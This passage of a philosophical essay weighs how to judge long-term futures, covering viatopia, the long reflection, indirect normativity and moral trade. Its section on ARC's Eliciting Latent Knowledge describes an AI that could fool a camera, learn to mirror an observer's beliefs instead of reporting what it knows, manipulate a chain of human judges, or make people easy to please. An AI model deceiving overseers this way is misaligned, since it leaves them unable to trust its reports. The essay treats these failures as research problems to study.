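This analysis leaves out the average view. On that view, if there are few other beings in the universe, the number of people hardly matters, and common-sense utopia could be close to the best future, but only if its people live nearly as well as any beings could. If the number of other beings is huge, the average view behaves like a critical-level view, and near-best futures are rare again. Views with a critical range don't fit the framework, because it assumes that any two prospects can be compared.

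The conclusion also has an implication that some readers won't accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best future, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than having that utopia for certain. They admit this isn't intuitively obvious. In one of their examples, someone divides her credence equally between three views that value this utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. If all three views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the average is about 0.53, just above halfway. Other ways of putting the views on one scale would change that result.

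If the argument is right, more value may be at stake in other problems than in Popper's urgent evils. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, would achieve a tenth of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value in expectation, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. He concedes that progress on the second task may be much harder.

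Even so, multiplication alone doesn't make piecemeal reform fail. In the five-factor model, raising any score improves the total, so a reformer can reach the best future without making things worse along the way. Her method also has her start with the lowest factor, where improvement helps most. Raising that factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total, while raising another from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%. But she has to know which factor is low. Abolitionists eventually persuaded others that slavery was wrong, and governments could still end it. If a society mistreats digital minds designed never to complain, its reformers may take much longer to notice, and by then an AI-enforced treaty may have made the mistreatment permanent.

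## Can policy aim at a good position instead of a final outcome?

Reformers can't correct a wrong that nobody has recognised, but they may be able to leave later generations better placed to recognise it and act. Several philosophers have therefore proposed judging policies by the position they leave society in, and postponing judgement of the final outcome.

### Arrows instead of a destination

One proposal doesn't require people to agree on any aim. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018, published 2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities people already have. On their approach, someone who now gives an aim such as economic equality a weight of X should give it a new weight, f(X), in the special circumstances superintelligence would create. The function f might add the same amount to everyone's starting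 weight, or it might change what the aim means. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. People with different priorities may still have reason to change them in the same direction.

The method works only if f follows some pattern. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if superintelligence had unrelated implications for each ideology, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and we would have to go back to arguing about which ideology is right. They also exclude advice that would be bad for everyone if everyone followed it. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other. "Attack each other more" would then be a pattern, but neither country would want it as a general policy.

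They sort their recommendations under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

Efficiency includes avoiding disasters that would leave everyone worse off. Suppose superintelligence leads to the discovery of a weapon that could destroy humanity and almost anyone could build cheaply. Even a government that now cares little about international control would want some way to impose it in time to prevent disaster. Bostrom and colleagues recommend "conditional stabilization", which means keeping drastic measures available for use if catastrophe would otherwise follow. Their examples include intensive global surveillance and a single world authority, either of which could also help a tyrant.

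Under allocation, they discuss how small amounts of concern could achieve a great deal if the world became extremely rich. Paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, and they think advanced AI could bring that about. Suppose that replacing factory farms would cost each person $500 a year. That is 5% of an income of $10,000, but only 0.05% of an income of $1 million. A planner willing to give up just 0.05% of people's incomes for the sake of animals would replace the farms at the higher income but not at the lower one. A planner who cared about animals at all would do so once incomes were high enough.

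Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. They restrict it to values that people have little reason to oppose apart from the cost. Wealth makes it cheaper to preserve a forest for the few people who love it, but doesn't settle whether to permit something that others think is wrong.

The population heading covers the creation of new minds. If digital minds could vote, the supporters of one party could copy themselves before an election. A democracy would then have to deny some people an equal vote, restrict copying, or let those who can afford the most copies win. One way to limit the problem is to split a single vote between the original and its copies, so that a mind and its 999 copies have one vote in total. People also have reason to give the freedom to reproduce less weight than they do now if one person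 can create a thousand adult descendants in an afternoon.

Process concerns how people make decisions. Many transactions are now acceptable only because people consent to them. If an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would mean much less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Here f changes what valid consent requires, and people can accept the change whether they value consent a little or a lot.

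The pattern in these examples has limits. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the paper, pointed out that the same facts may matter in barely related ways to someone who thinks mainly about material consumption and someone who thinks mainly about dignity and relationships.

The pattern seems weakest for the size of the future, where f looks very much like a lookup table. One aim in Bostrom and colleagues' list is for life from Earth to eventually reach its full potential, which could involve settling space. If superintelligence makes that possible, a totalist should give much more weight to growth. Someone who counts only existing people has no such reason to do so, and a negative utilitarian should give growth less weight than before, because more lives would mean more suffering.

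### Stopping to think

A more ambitious idea is for humanity to make itself safe and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted this as the "long reflection". The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait.

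Estimates of how long a long reflection would take vary widely. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions ranging from centuries (Ord) to thousands or millions of years (a 2019 forum post by Wei Dai). MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years, but now thinks it might not take very long because superintelligence could do so much thinking quickly. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, warns that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". If people have to change as well as learn, faster computers may not shorten the process much.

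The plan assumes that humanity can become safe first and choose its values afterwards. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* reports the objection that these stages can't be separated, because the steps that reduce risk may settle questions the reflection was supposed to leave open. For example, creating a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would already settle much about who holds power. The government would also have to stop anyone from leaving for another star during the reflection.

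A long pause could even make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could undermine both rationality and moral progress. This fits Mill's point about experiments in living. People who debate different ways of life without trying them may lose their best source of evidence.

### On track for somewhere good

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a position from which society can find its way to a near-best future without first deciding what that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where to go. This approach gives society a direction, which piecemeal reform does not, without picking a destination as utopianism does.

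John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which are useful to a society whatever future it aims for. His provisional list has five: material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer its future. It should keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. It should also make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

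In a footnote, he defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He sets the best feasible outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows can count it against the outcome.

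The definition allows a high risk of extinction. With extinction valued at 0 and the best feasible outcome at 1, a society with a 40% chance of extinction still qualifies if it would otherwise reach the best outcome, while one that is certain to reach a pleasant future worth 0.45 does not. MacAskill presumably wouldn't accept such a high risk, since his list includes very low catastrophic risk, but the definition itself doesn't rule it out.

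### Who should hold power

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said he thinks a viatopia should spread power widely. Many people who worry about extinction would instead concentrate power in a few hands until the danger has passed. MacAskill thinks that any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, even after reflection, and that people who gain total power tend to be unusually bad and to stop hearing criticism.

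He hopes groups with different values could then trade. Suppose one group cares mainly about Earth and its surroundings, and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could keep what is nearby and leave the distant galaxies to the second, and each might get 99.99% of what it wants.

Trade works less well when both groups want the same galaxies. If they disagree about which kind of happiness is best, dividing the galaxies equally gives each group half of what it could have had. They can do better only if both groups consider some hybrid kind of life more than half as good as their favorite, and MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't one. His biggest worry is extortion, in which someone threatens to create suffering unless others meet her demands. A system that rewards such threats would produce more of them.

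Bostrom and colleagues are more open to concentrated power. They say that preparing for catastrophic failures of coordination could involve a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. This disagreement makes a question David Mathers asked when MacAskill posted his essay on a forum more pressing. If people are bad at describing utopia, why would they be better at describing viatopia? MacAskill's comparison with the travellers is a partial answer, since it is often easier to see that higher ground would help than where to go afterwards. But people who want to keep a good future possible still disagree about whether one actor should be able to control the world.

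### When waiting is worth the cost

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, usually with better information. Keeping options open means giving something up, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what later people will do with those options.

Suppose a society must choose between two permanent futures, one worth 100 and the other worth 0, and has a 60% chance of picking the better one today. Committing now has an expected value of 60. Waiting loses 10 units of value and leaves the choice to a later generation.

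| What the later generation does | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Picks the better future 90% of the time | 80 |
| Picks the better future 60% of the time, as people would today | 50 |
| Identifies the better future 90% of the time, but acts on this only 70% of the time and otherwise settles for the worse one | 53 |
| Picks the better future 85% of the time, the worse one 5% of the time, and a third future worth −200 the rest of the time | 55 |

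Waiting is worthwhile only in the first row. In general, it is worthwhile only if the later generation is more than ten percentage points better at choosing than people today. If the better future were worth 1,000 instead of 100, an improvement of just over one point would be enough. This helps explain why people who expect an enormous future are so willing to wait.

Later generations may not choose much better. Dai, who also commented on MacAskill's post, said that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect on their values well. He thought that solving this might require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* likewise argues that people aren't ready for very powerful technologies, partly because they don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-range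 strategy. It proposes a long process of fixing such flaws, but says the process may fail.

A society can also know what is best and not do it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this is probably the most likely way for reflection to fail, since people often accept the arguments for giving to charity or becoming vegetarian without changing their behavior. Careful reflection also might not lead people to agree.

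Whether later generations would act on what they learn matters especially to pessimists. Someone who suspects that it would be better if no more people were born might still support humanity's survival for now, because a later generation could find out whether she is right, while extinction is final. But this gives her a reason to wait only if that generation would stop having children once it learned she was right. A thriving civilisation seems very unlikely to do that, so the option of deciding later may be worth almost nothing to her.

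In the last row of the table, the later generation usually chooses well, but it can choose something terrible that committing today would have ruled out. The society could try to forbid the terrible future in advance and leave the other two open. This makes sense when almost everyone agrees that a future is terrible, as with a trillion tortured people. It is much harder when a future is terrible only on some views. A critical-level theorist might want to forbid creating ten trillion barely happy digital minds, while a totalist might think the ban would rule out the best future available.

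### Goods for any purpose

Societal primary goods are supposed to help a society achieve its aims, whatever they are. Some societies have terrible aims, and the same goods would help them too, so each good on MacAskill's list could also make the future worse.

| Good | How it could make the future worse |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Owners could afford to create vast numbers of miserable digital minds. |
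| Science and technology | Someone could build a weapon that kills everyone. |
| Coordination | A few governments could agree to shut out all rivals forever. |
| Gains from trade | People could profit by threatening to cause suffering. |
| Low catastrophic risk | Humanity could survive to create a future that, on some views, is worse than none. |

MacAskill can reply that he doesn't recommend these goods by themselves. A society that reflects well and gives many people a say would be less likely to misuse them. That seems right, but the case for abundance or technology then depends on how well the society can steer, and Dai's doubts apply directly to that ability.

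The last row is different because better steering doesn't necessarily remove the objection. On views that give priority to preventing suffering, almost any large future is bad, so a society that keeps a large future possible is taking a risk for something that has no value on these views. Someone with such a view could still support viatopia if she expected the alternative to be a large future with more suffering.

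Stability raises a separate problem, because a procedure for correcting mistakes can also protect them. MacAskill agreed with his interviewer that the US Constitutional Convention is a good analogy for viatopia, because its members settled on procedures instead of a complete picture of the country's future. He said that a society can lock in a method that doesn't itself involve lock-in. But the Constitution's amendment procedure protected one of the worst mistakes by barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That protection expired after twenty years, but AI could allow a similar clause to last indefinitely.

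Waiting also affects generations unequally. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care a lot about their own survival, or their families', may judge a path mainly by whether it brings life-extending medicine in time. If society delays only the settlement of distant galaxies, people alive now might lose very little. But if it delays superintelligence for several centuries, they will all die first unless someone develops the medicine another way. Bostrom's later work on timing reaches similar conclusions.

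Not everyone even wants to reflect. Hanson calls the long reflection "spectacularly bad". *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes his opposition to a difference in values. On this account, he doesn't particularly want the future to go well by present human standards, so steering it by those standards has little appeal for him. Whether or not that is fair to Hanson, the proposal clearly favours people who want present values, suitably improved, to shape the future over people who would let competition decide.

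### What would a piecemeal reformer do differently?

Simon, a forum commenter, pointed out that piecemeal reformers also want abundance, knowledge and safety, and asked for examples where the two approaches recommend different actions. MacAskill's interviewer later asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous. MacAskill said it is deliberately a framework for organising people's thinking, but that it does lead to different advice, especially about speed.

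A piecemeal reformer may conclude that advanced AI should arrive as soon as possible, because disease and poverty kill enormous numbers of people and AI might end both. Someone aiming for viatopia might accept slower progress against disease to avoid a permanent dictatorship. Tristan Katz, another commenter, wanted MacAskill to go further and say explicitly that the priority is to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe.

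The interviewer objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, this is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate than present deaths, and that the piecemeal approach gives us no way to judge one problem much more important than another. The first point is fair, but the second is overstated, because Popper's reformer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils, and the death of everyone alive would surely be one of them.

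The advice differs more clearly from piecemeal reform when nobody alive would suffer. Suppose a treaty gives one company a permanent claim to all resources beyond the solar system. Nobody is ill, poor or in danger because of it, so a piecemeal reformer may not give it much attention. MacAskill would probably consider it one of the most important decisions ever made, because it would put most of the future under the control of people whose values are probably wrong. But he can say this only because he thinks a future controlled by one company would be far worse than one shaped by many groups. So his advice relies most on comparing total futures in the cases where it differs most from the reformer's.

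People can combine the two approaches. Charbel Raphael suggests a budget for solving pressing problems one by one, local experiments with different visions of society, and viatopia as a shared long-term aim. This division seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide how much money to move from urgent problems to the long-term aim.

### How much ranking is left

Calling a society a viatopia means saying how good its possible futures are compared with the best one. This doesn't require a full ranking of futures if the society is good at finding out which future is better.

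Suppose a society will eventually choose between the two futures from the opening example, ten billion humans at welfare level 200 and ten trillion digital minds at level 1. If the better one counts as the best feasible outcome, with a value of 1, and a future with nobody in it has a value of 0, we can calculate how likely the society must be to choose correctly to meet MacAskill's standard of one half.

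| View | Human future | Digital future | Chance of choosing correctly needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.2 | 1 | 38% |
| Average | 1 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Critical-level, with a level of 2 | 1 | −5.05 | 92% |

On the critical-level view, for instance, a society with a 92% chance of choosing correctly has an expected value of about 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 5.05, or 0.52. The chance has to be high because the wrong choice is much worse than extinction.

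The society is a viatopia on all three views if it would have at least a 92% chance of choosing correctly whichever one is true. A judge today could recognise this without knowing which view is true or which future is better. This advantage over having to choose a future now is the strongest reason to aim for a good position.

The advantage disappears if the choice depends on luck or on who happens to be in power. The society would then have the same chance of ending up with the human future whichever view is true. That chance would have to be no higher than about 63% to meet the standard on the total view, but at least 92% to meet it on the critical-level view, so no such society could be a viatopia on both.

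The 92% figure depends on how bad a mistake would be on each view, even for a society that chooses well. If we raise the critical level from 2 to 5, the society has to be right 98% of the time. A judge therefore needs some idea of which theories to take seriously and how much is at stake on each, though she doesn't have to decide between them.

She can often compare positions without any such figures. Most views would rank a society that can still debate and correct its treatment of digital minds above one that has permanently banned the subject, other things being equal. It is harder to decide how many years of delay, or how much extra risk of extinction, is worth accepting to reach the better position. To decide this, she has to estimate how reliably the later society would choose well, and she can't test that by checking its answers, because she doesn't know which answers are right.

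## Can the judgement be handed to better judges?

People who can't rank two futures might still be able to choose who should rank them. They could hand the question to wiser versions of themselves, to their successors, or to AI systems. Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The designers of a powerful AI specify a process for finding out which outcomes are good, rather than specifying the outcomes themselves, and the AI acts on the result.

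Suppose designers build the total view into an AI, and it creates the ten trillion digital minds of the opening example. If the correct view has a critical level of 2, the resulting world is worse than an empty one. If the designers specify a process instead, they can be wrong about population ethics without causing this outcome, as long as the process is sound. Bostrom also speculated that human brains are badly suited to philosophy, and compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, making these philosophers' current theories permanent would be a mistake.

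### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the best-known process in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without giving him what he wants, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

Yudkowsky's AI would work out the volition of everyone now alive. It would start with a model of each person's mind, add its own knowledge of the world, and predict what people would want if they:

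- knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways to get what they want;
- were more like the people they wish they were, so that a man who wants to kill someone out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, would no longer want to;
- had "grown up farther together", arguing with and learning from one another instead of reflecting alone.

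The AI would then look for wishes that many people share. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would give a person's wish less influence if the prediction was very uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the person today could not understand it.

These discounts apply more to creating things than to preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning, the AI would need much more agreement to create ten trillion digital minds than to prevent someone else from creating them. This caution seems sensible, but it isn't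 neutral between population axiologies, because a totalist thinks that failing to create an enormous number of good lives can be as bad as a catastrophe.

The first task of Yudkowsky's process is to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all. He doesn't expect it to produce a finished ranking of futures. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He called the essay obsolete when he published it, partly because his rules about agreement could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt.

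In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) also recommends this kind of process over programming in a particular moral theory. But the designers still have to make some moral choices, such as whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky gives the programmers no more say than anyone else and starts from people alive now. Animals and future digital minds then matter only as far as those people would care about them on reflection.

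Bostrom considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which avoids the question of whose wishes count but assumes there are moral facts to find. He also noted that people might not like the answer. If pleasure is all that matters, the AI might convert everything it can reach, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He was inclined to keep the Milky Way for people even if morality required otherwise. Someone who shares that inclination doesn't want to hand over the judgement unconditionally.

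### A chain of short judgements

A more recent proposal requires less of any one judge. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The report is mainly about how to make an AI say honestly what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and might find a plan that leaves the diamond looking safe on camera when a thief has taken it.

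The appendix supposes that researchers have solved this problem, at least for simple factual questions. People could then ask whether the humans on camera are alive and really are who they seem to be. But they still couldn't usefully ask how good an action's long-run consequences would be, because the answer might depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest the following procedure:

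1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts what would follow from each.
2. A person questions the AI about the next 24 hours and picks the future person she would most like to judge next. This will usually be herself tomorrow, in whichever world tomorrow goes best for her, but it could be someone wiser.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, whom the next one would pick, and so on through a long chain.
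4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best.

Nobody in the chain evaluates the far future until she has learned enough to do so. The AI mainly needs to keep people safe and gain resources and influence that they can use once they know what they want, and it doesn't need to predict the last person's opinions in detail. The proposal therefore assumes that people are willing to wait and that the AI can keep them safe while gaining influence.

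The chain could fail. Suppose it starts with a judge called Anna, and one of the AI's possible actions would create ten trillion digital minds whose suffering would be hard to recognise. The AI shows Anna two versions of herself tomorrow, both fed, healthy and cheerful. One has spent the evening reading, and the other has met a charming stranger who convinced her that software can't suffer. Anna asks whether both are safe and whether both are really her, and the AI truthfully says yes. She sees no reason to prefer either, and happens to pick the one who met the stranger.

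At the next link, this new Anna chooses between a researcher who has studied digital minds for years and a friend who shares her new belief. She thinks the researcher is confused about the basic facts, so she picks the friend, which is reasonable given what she believes. Everyone after that may be careful and honest, but they all trust people who agree that software can't suffer, and the last person approves the plan.

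The error began at the first link because Anna couldn't see the difference that mattered. It wasn't corrected at the second because she used her mistaken belief to decide whom to trust. The chain could also go wrong if the AI mispredicted what tomorrow's Anna would say.

Even rare errors add up over a long chain. If each daily link has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error and nobody corrects errors, the chance of avoiding one is about 69% over a year but only 3% over ten years. But if each link also has a 1% chance of repairing an existing error, the chain is sound about 91% of the time in the long run. Anna's mistake is dangerous mainly because it makes her avoid the people who could correct it.

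### Spotting manipulation by its rarity

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and don't expect the AI to recognise every subtle manipulation. Their tentative solution relies on manipulation being rare. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advertisement that leads you, five years later, to devote your life to making paperclips. You may find nothing wrong with how you reached that conclusion. But if you had seen any of a thousand other advertisements, you would probably have thought the paperclips were a waste. The AI can discount the conclusion because you reach it in so few of the futures that looked equally good to you beforehand.

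They also want someone from outside a possible world to evaluate it. Otherwise the AI could score well by making people easy to please instead of doing what they wanted.

The appeal to rarity has a weakness, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with air. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the sane conclusions would be the unusual ones. They therefore suggest giving more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. This works for air but may not help with new moral questions. Suppose that only one version of Anna in a thousand meets the researcher and learns that the digital minds are suffering. Her conclusion is as unusual as the paperclip enthusiast's, and human history offers no guidance about digital minds, so a rule meant to filter out rare manipulation could also filter out her insight.

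Christiano and colleagues reply to the general worry by pointing out that everyone already makes choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes that the person they become will choose well. This is true, but when people make mistakes in ordinary life, others who started from different beliefs can often correct them. A chain of delegation that begins with one person and ends with a verdict for everybody has less of this protection, unless she delegates to people who disagree with her.

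In the forum discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, one participant says that people should decide when and how AI enters their moral deliberation, and should not have to deploy it merely to stay competitive. Every proposal they have seen for replacing the normal process of deliberation has seemed "really bad" to them. Under the participant's approach, an AI would protect the judges and answer their factual questions, but the judges would still have to do the moral thinking.

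### Which ideal self?

Both proposals assume that reflection improves a person's judgement. But the same person could reflect in several ways and reach different conclusions. Critics of full-information accounts, such as Sobel and Rosati, doubted that one person could take in everything an ideal judge would need to know. Even if she could, she would still have to decide what to do with that information.

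Suppose Ben finds the Repugnant Conclusion absurd but also finds each step of the argument for it convincing. One idealised version of Ben accepts the conclusion because he gives more weight to simple general principles, while another rejects it because he gives more weight to reactions to particular cases. They know the same facts, and neither has made a logical mistake. A third might end up agreeing with whichever argument he heard first.

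The actual Ben could say which way of reflecting he trusts most, but he may be as torn about this as he is about populations. If we instead ask what he would say after ideal reflection, we have to decide which ideal to use, which was the original question. Asking whether he would approve of the process afterwards is a weak test, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be glad it happened.

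Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists several such choices, including how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences and how far reflection may take them from their original views. Citing an essay by Joe Carlsmith, it also suggests that many people would see their idealised selves as alien and ignore their advice.

If value depends on what Ben's idealised selves prefer, disagreement among them may mean there is no fact about which future is better for Ben to choose. If there are moral facts, one of them may be right, but he still can't tell which self that is. In either case, he can rely on whatever his idealised selves agree about. All of them would presumably reject a future of a trillion tortured people. They are much less likely to agree about the human and digital futures.

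### Choosing a judge without knowing the answers

Someone too limited to evaluate futures may also be too limited to recognise a person who can. If Anna can't tell whether digital minds suffer, she will find it hard to tell which expert on digital minds is right.

But judging a process can be easier than judging its result. A patient who knows no medicine can choose a surgeon by asking how many of the surgeon's patients recovered. A reader may be able to check each line of a proof they could never have discovered. A voter may have no opinion on a complicated trial but know that the defendant's brother should not be the judge.

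These examples work for different reasons. The surgeon has a record of results that anyone can see, and her next operation will be much like her previous ones. Any mistake in the proof is in a particular line, where a careful reader can find it. The judge's family tie is an obvious source of bias, whatever the right verdict is. So a person with limited judgement can choose a good delegate if the delegate has a record on similar questions, the person can check the reasoning in small steps, or the likely sources of error are visible. They also need some protection against delegates who are good only at seeming trustworthy.

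Nobody has a record of ranking total futures correctly, so Anna would have to rely on judges' success on easier questions and hope that it carries over. *Eliciting latent knowledge* shows why it might not. Suppose people train an AI to answer questions about the vault, using only cases where they are sure of the answer. The AI might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods would give the same answers in training, because the people were right in every case. The answers would differ only when a thief had fooled the camera, which is when people need the AI's help.

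The same could happen with moral questions. An AI that understands what makes lives valuable and an AI that merely predicts human opinion would both condemn the future of a trillion tortured people. If both passed a thousand such tests, the results would give no reason to trust one more than the other about digital minds. In the vault example, people could at least open the door later and look for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately confine their proposal to questions with unambiguous answers, which many questions in population ethics lack.

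Tests can still rule out bad judges. If an AI comparing the human and digital futures prefers whichever one it reads about first, its preference depends on something irrelevant. Anna can notice this without knowing which future is better.

### Language models as moral judges

Psychologists have run tests like this on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined to recommend doing nothing when a moral rule conflicted with good consequences.

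Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers changed the wording of a question. Such a model might tell a government "no" whether it asked "Should we permit these digital minds?" or "Should we ban them?" Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a general language model into a chatbot. Developers have since replaced the tested models, so the results may not apply to current systems. They do show that a model can give fluent moral advice and still fail a basic test of consistency.

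Agreement with human judgements is harder to interpret. A model that agreed with Caviola and colleagues' participants about miserable civilisations, for example, would be repeating what looks like a mistake. A model that disagreed might have avoided that mistake or might have a different bias.

People could take advice from AI and still make the decision themselves, but they may not notice how much the advice affects them. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023). Participants read advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then gave their own opinion. Their opinions shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. Since the advice moved the two groups in opposite directions, it can't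 have brought both closer to the truth.

An adviser might do better by pointing out consequences of what a person already believes. For example, it could tell someone who prefers the larger of two miserable civilisations that the extra people only add to the suffering. She could check this herself, and would probably change her mind for a good reason. But the method is less useful for the impossibility theorems, where people can see the contradiction and still not know which principle to give up. If the adviser then recommended one to give up, it would be making the moral judgement for them.

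### Would everyone end up agreeing?

The choice of judge would matter much less if everyone who reflected well reached the same conclusions and acted on them. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts expected something like this. They thought even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

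Forethought is more doubtful. People with very different moral views now agree that health and wealth are good, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, people could pursue more specific aims. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want minds in a state of uniform bliss, while someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters might object that such minds hardly prefer anything. People may also agree today because they have not reflected much, and small differences between their views could become large as they reflect further.

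Past moral progress gives some grounds for hope. But people who grew up with modern values would tend to think history has moved in the right direction whether or not it had. Much of that progress also came from people who campaigned against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't campaign, and digital minds that were content with their treatment would not try to.

*Convergence and Compromise* bases its central argument on two possibilities. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them are unwilling to act on them. If there are no such facts, there is little reason to expect people who start with different moral views to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has had.

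The second half of this argument seems stronger than the first. People have sometimes accepted moral demands that would have seemed bizarre to their ancestors, and a slow process might lead them to accept stranger ones. But if nothing makes one answer correct, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same one.

Forethought doubts that people would spend most of their resources altruistically, even though extreme wealth would let them be generous with little sacrifice. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion. Some people may also want more galaxies just to own them, or as monuments to themselves.

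### Trading without agreeing

Forethought considers trade a more likely route to a very good future than agreement. In a moral trade, two people can both gain, and at least one of them is trying to make the world better by her own standards. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering. They can make this trade without either persuading the other or anyone deciding who is right.

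Dividing resources is the simplest kind of trade, but it can fail when one side thinks the other's project is bad. Suppose that the human and digital futures from the opening example need the same resources, and that a totalist and someone with a critical level of 2 have equal power. The table gives the value of several outcomes on each view, in trillions.

| Outcome | Total view | Critical level of 2 |
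|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 200 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 10 trillion digital minds at 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Half the resources for each | 6 | −4.01 |
| 3 trillion digital minds at 3 | 9 | 3 |

Dividing the resources equally produces five trillion lives that the critical-level theorist thinks should not exist, and she would prefer an empty future. But if the same hardware could support three trillion minds at level 3, both sides would prefer this to an equal division, because the totalist would get nine tenths of what he wanted and the critical-level theorist would get more than the human future would have given her.

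These numbers are favourable to compromise, and MacAskill doubts that such a good middle option usually exists. A third person who accepts the average view would also object, because the average is only 3 in the compromise and 200 in the human future. She would get something in return only if she were powerful enough to demand it.

Trade therefore avoids the need to choose a single judge, but the outcome depends on whether people who hold the correct view, if there is one, have enough power to bargain. Forethought considers cases where they have as little as a millionth of all power. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.
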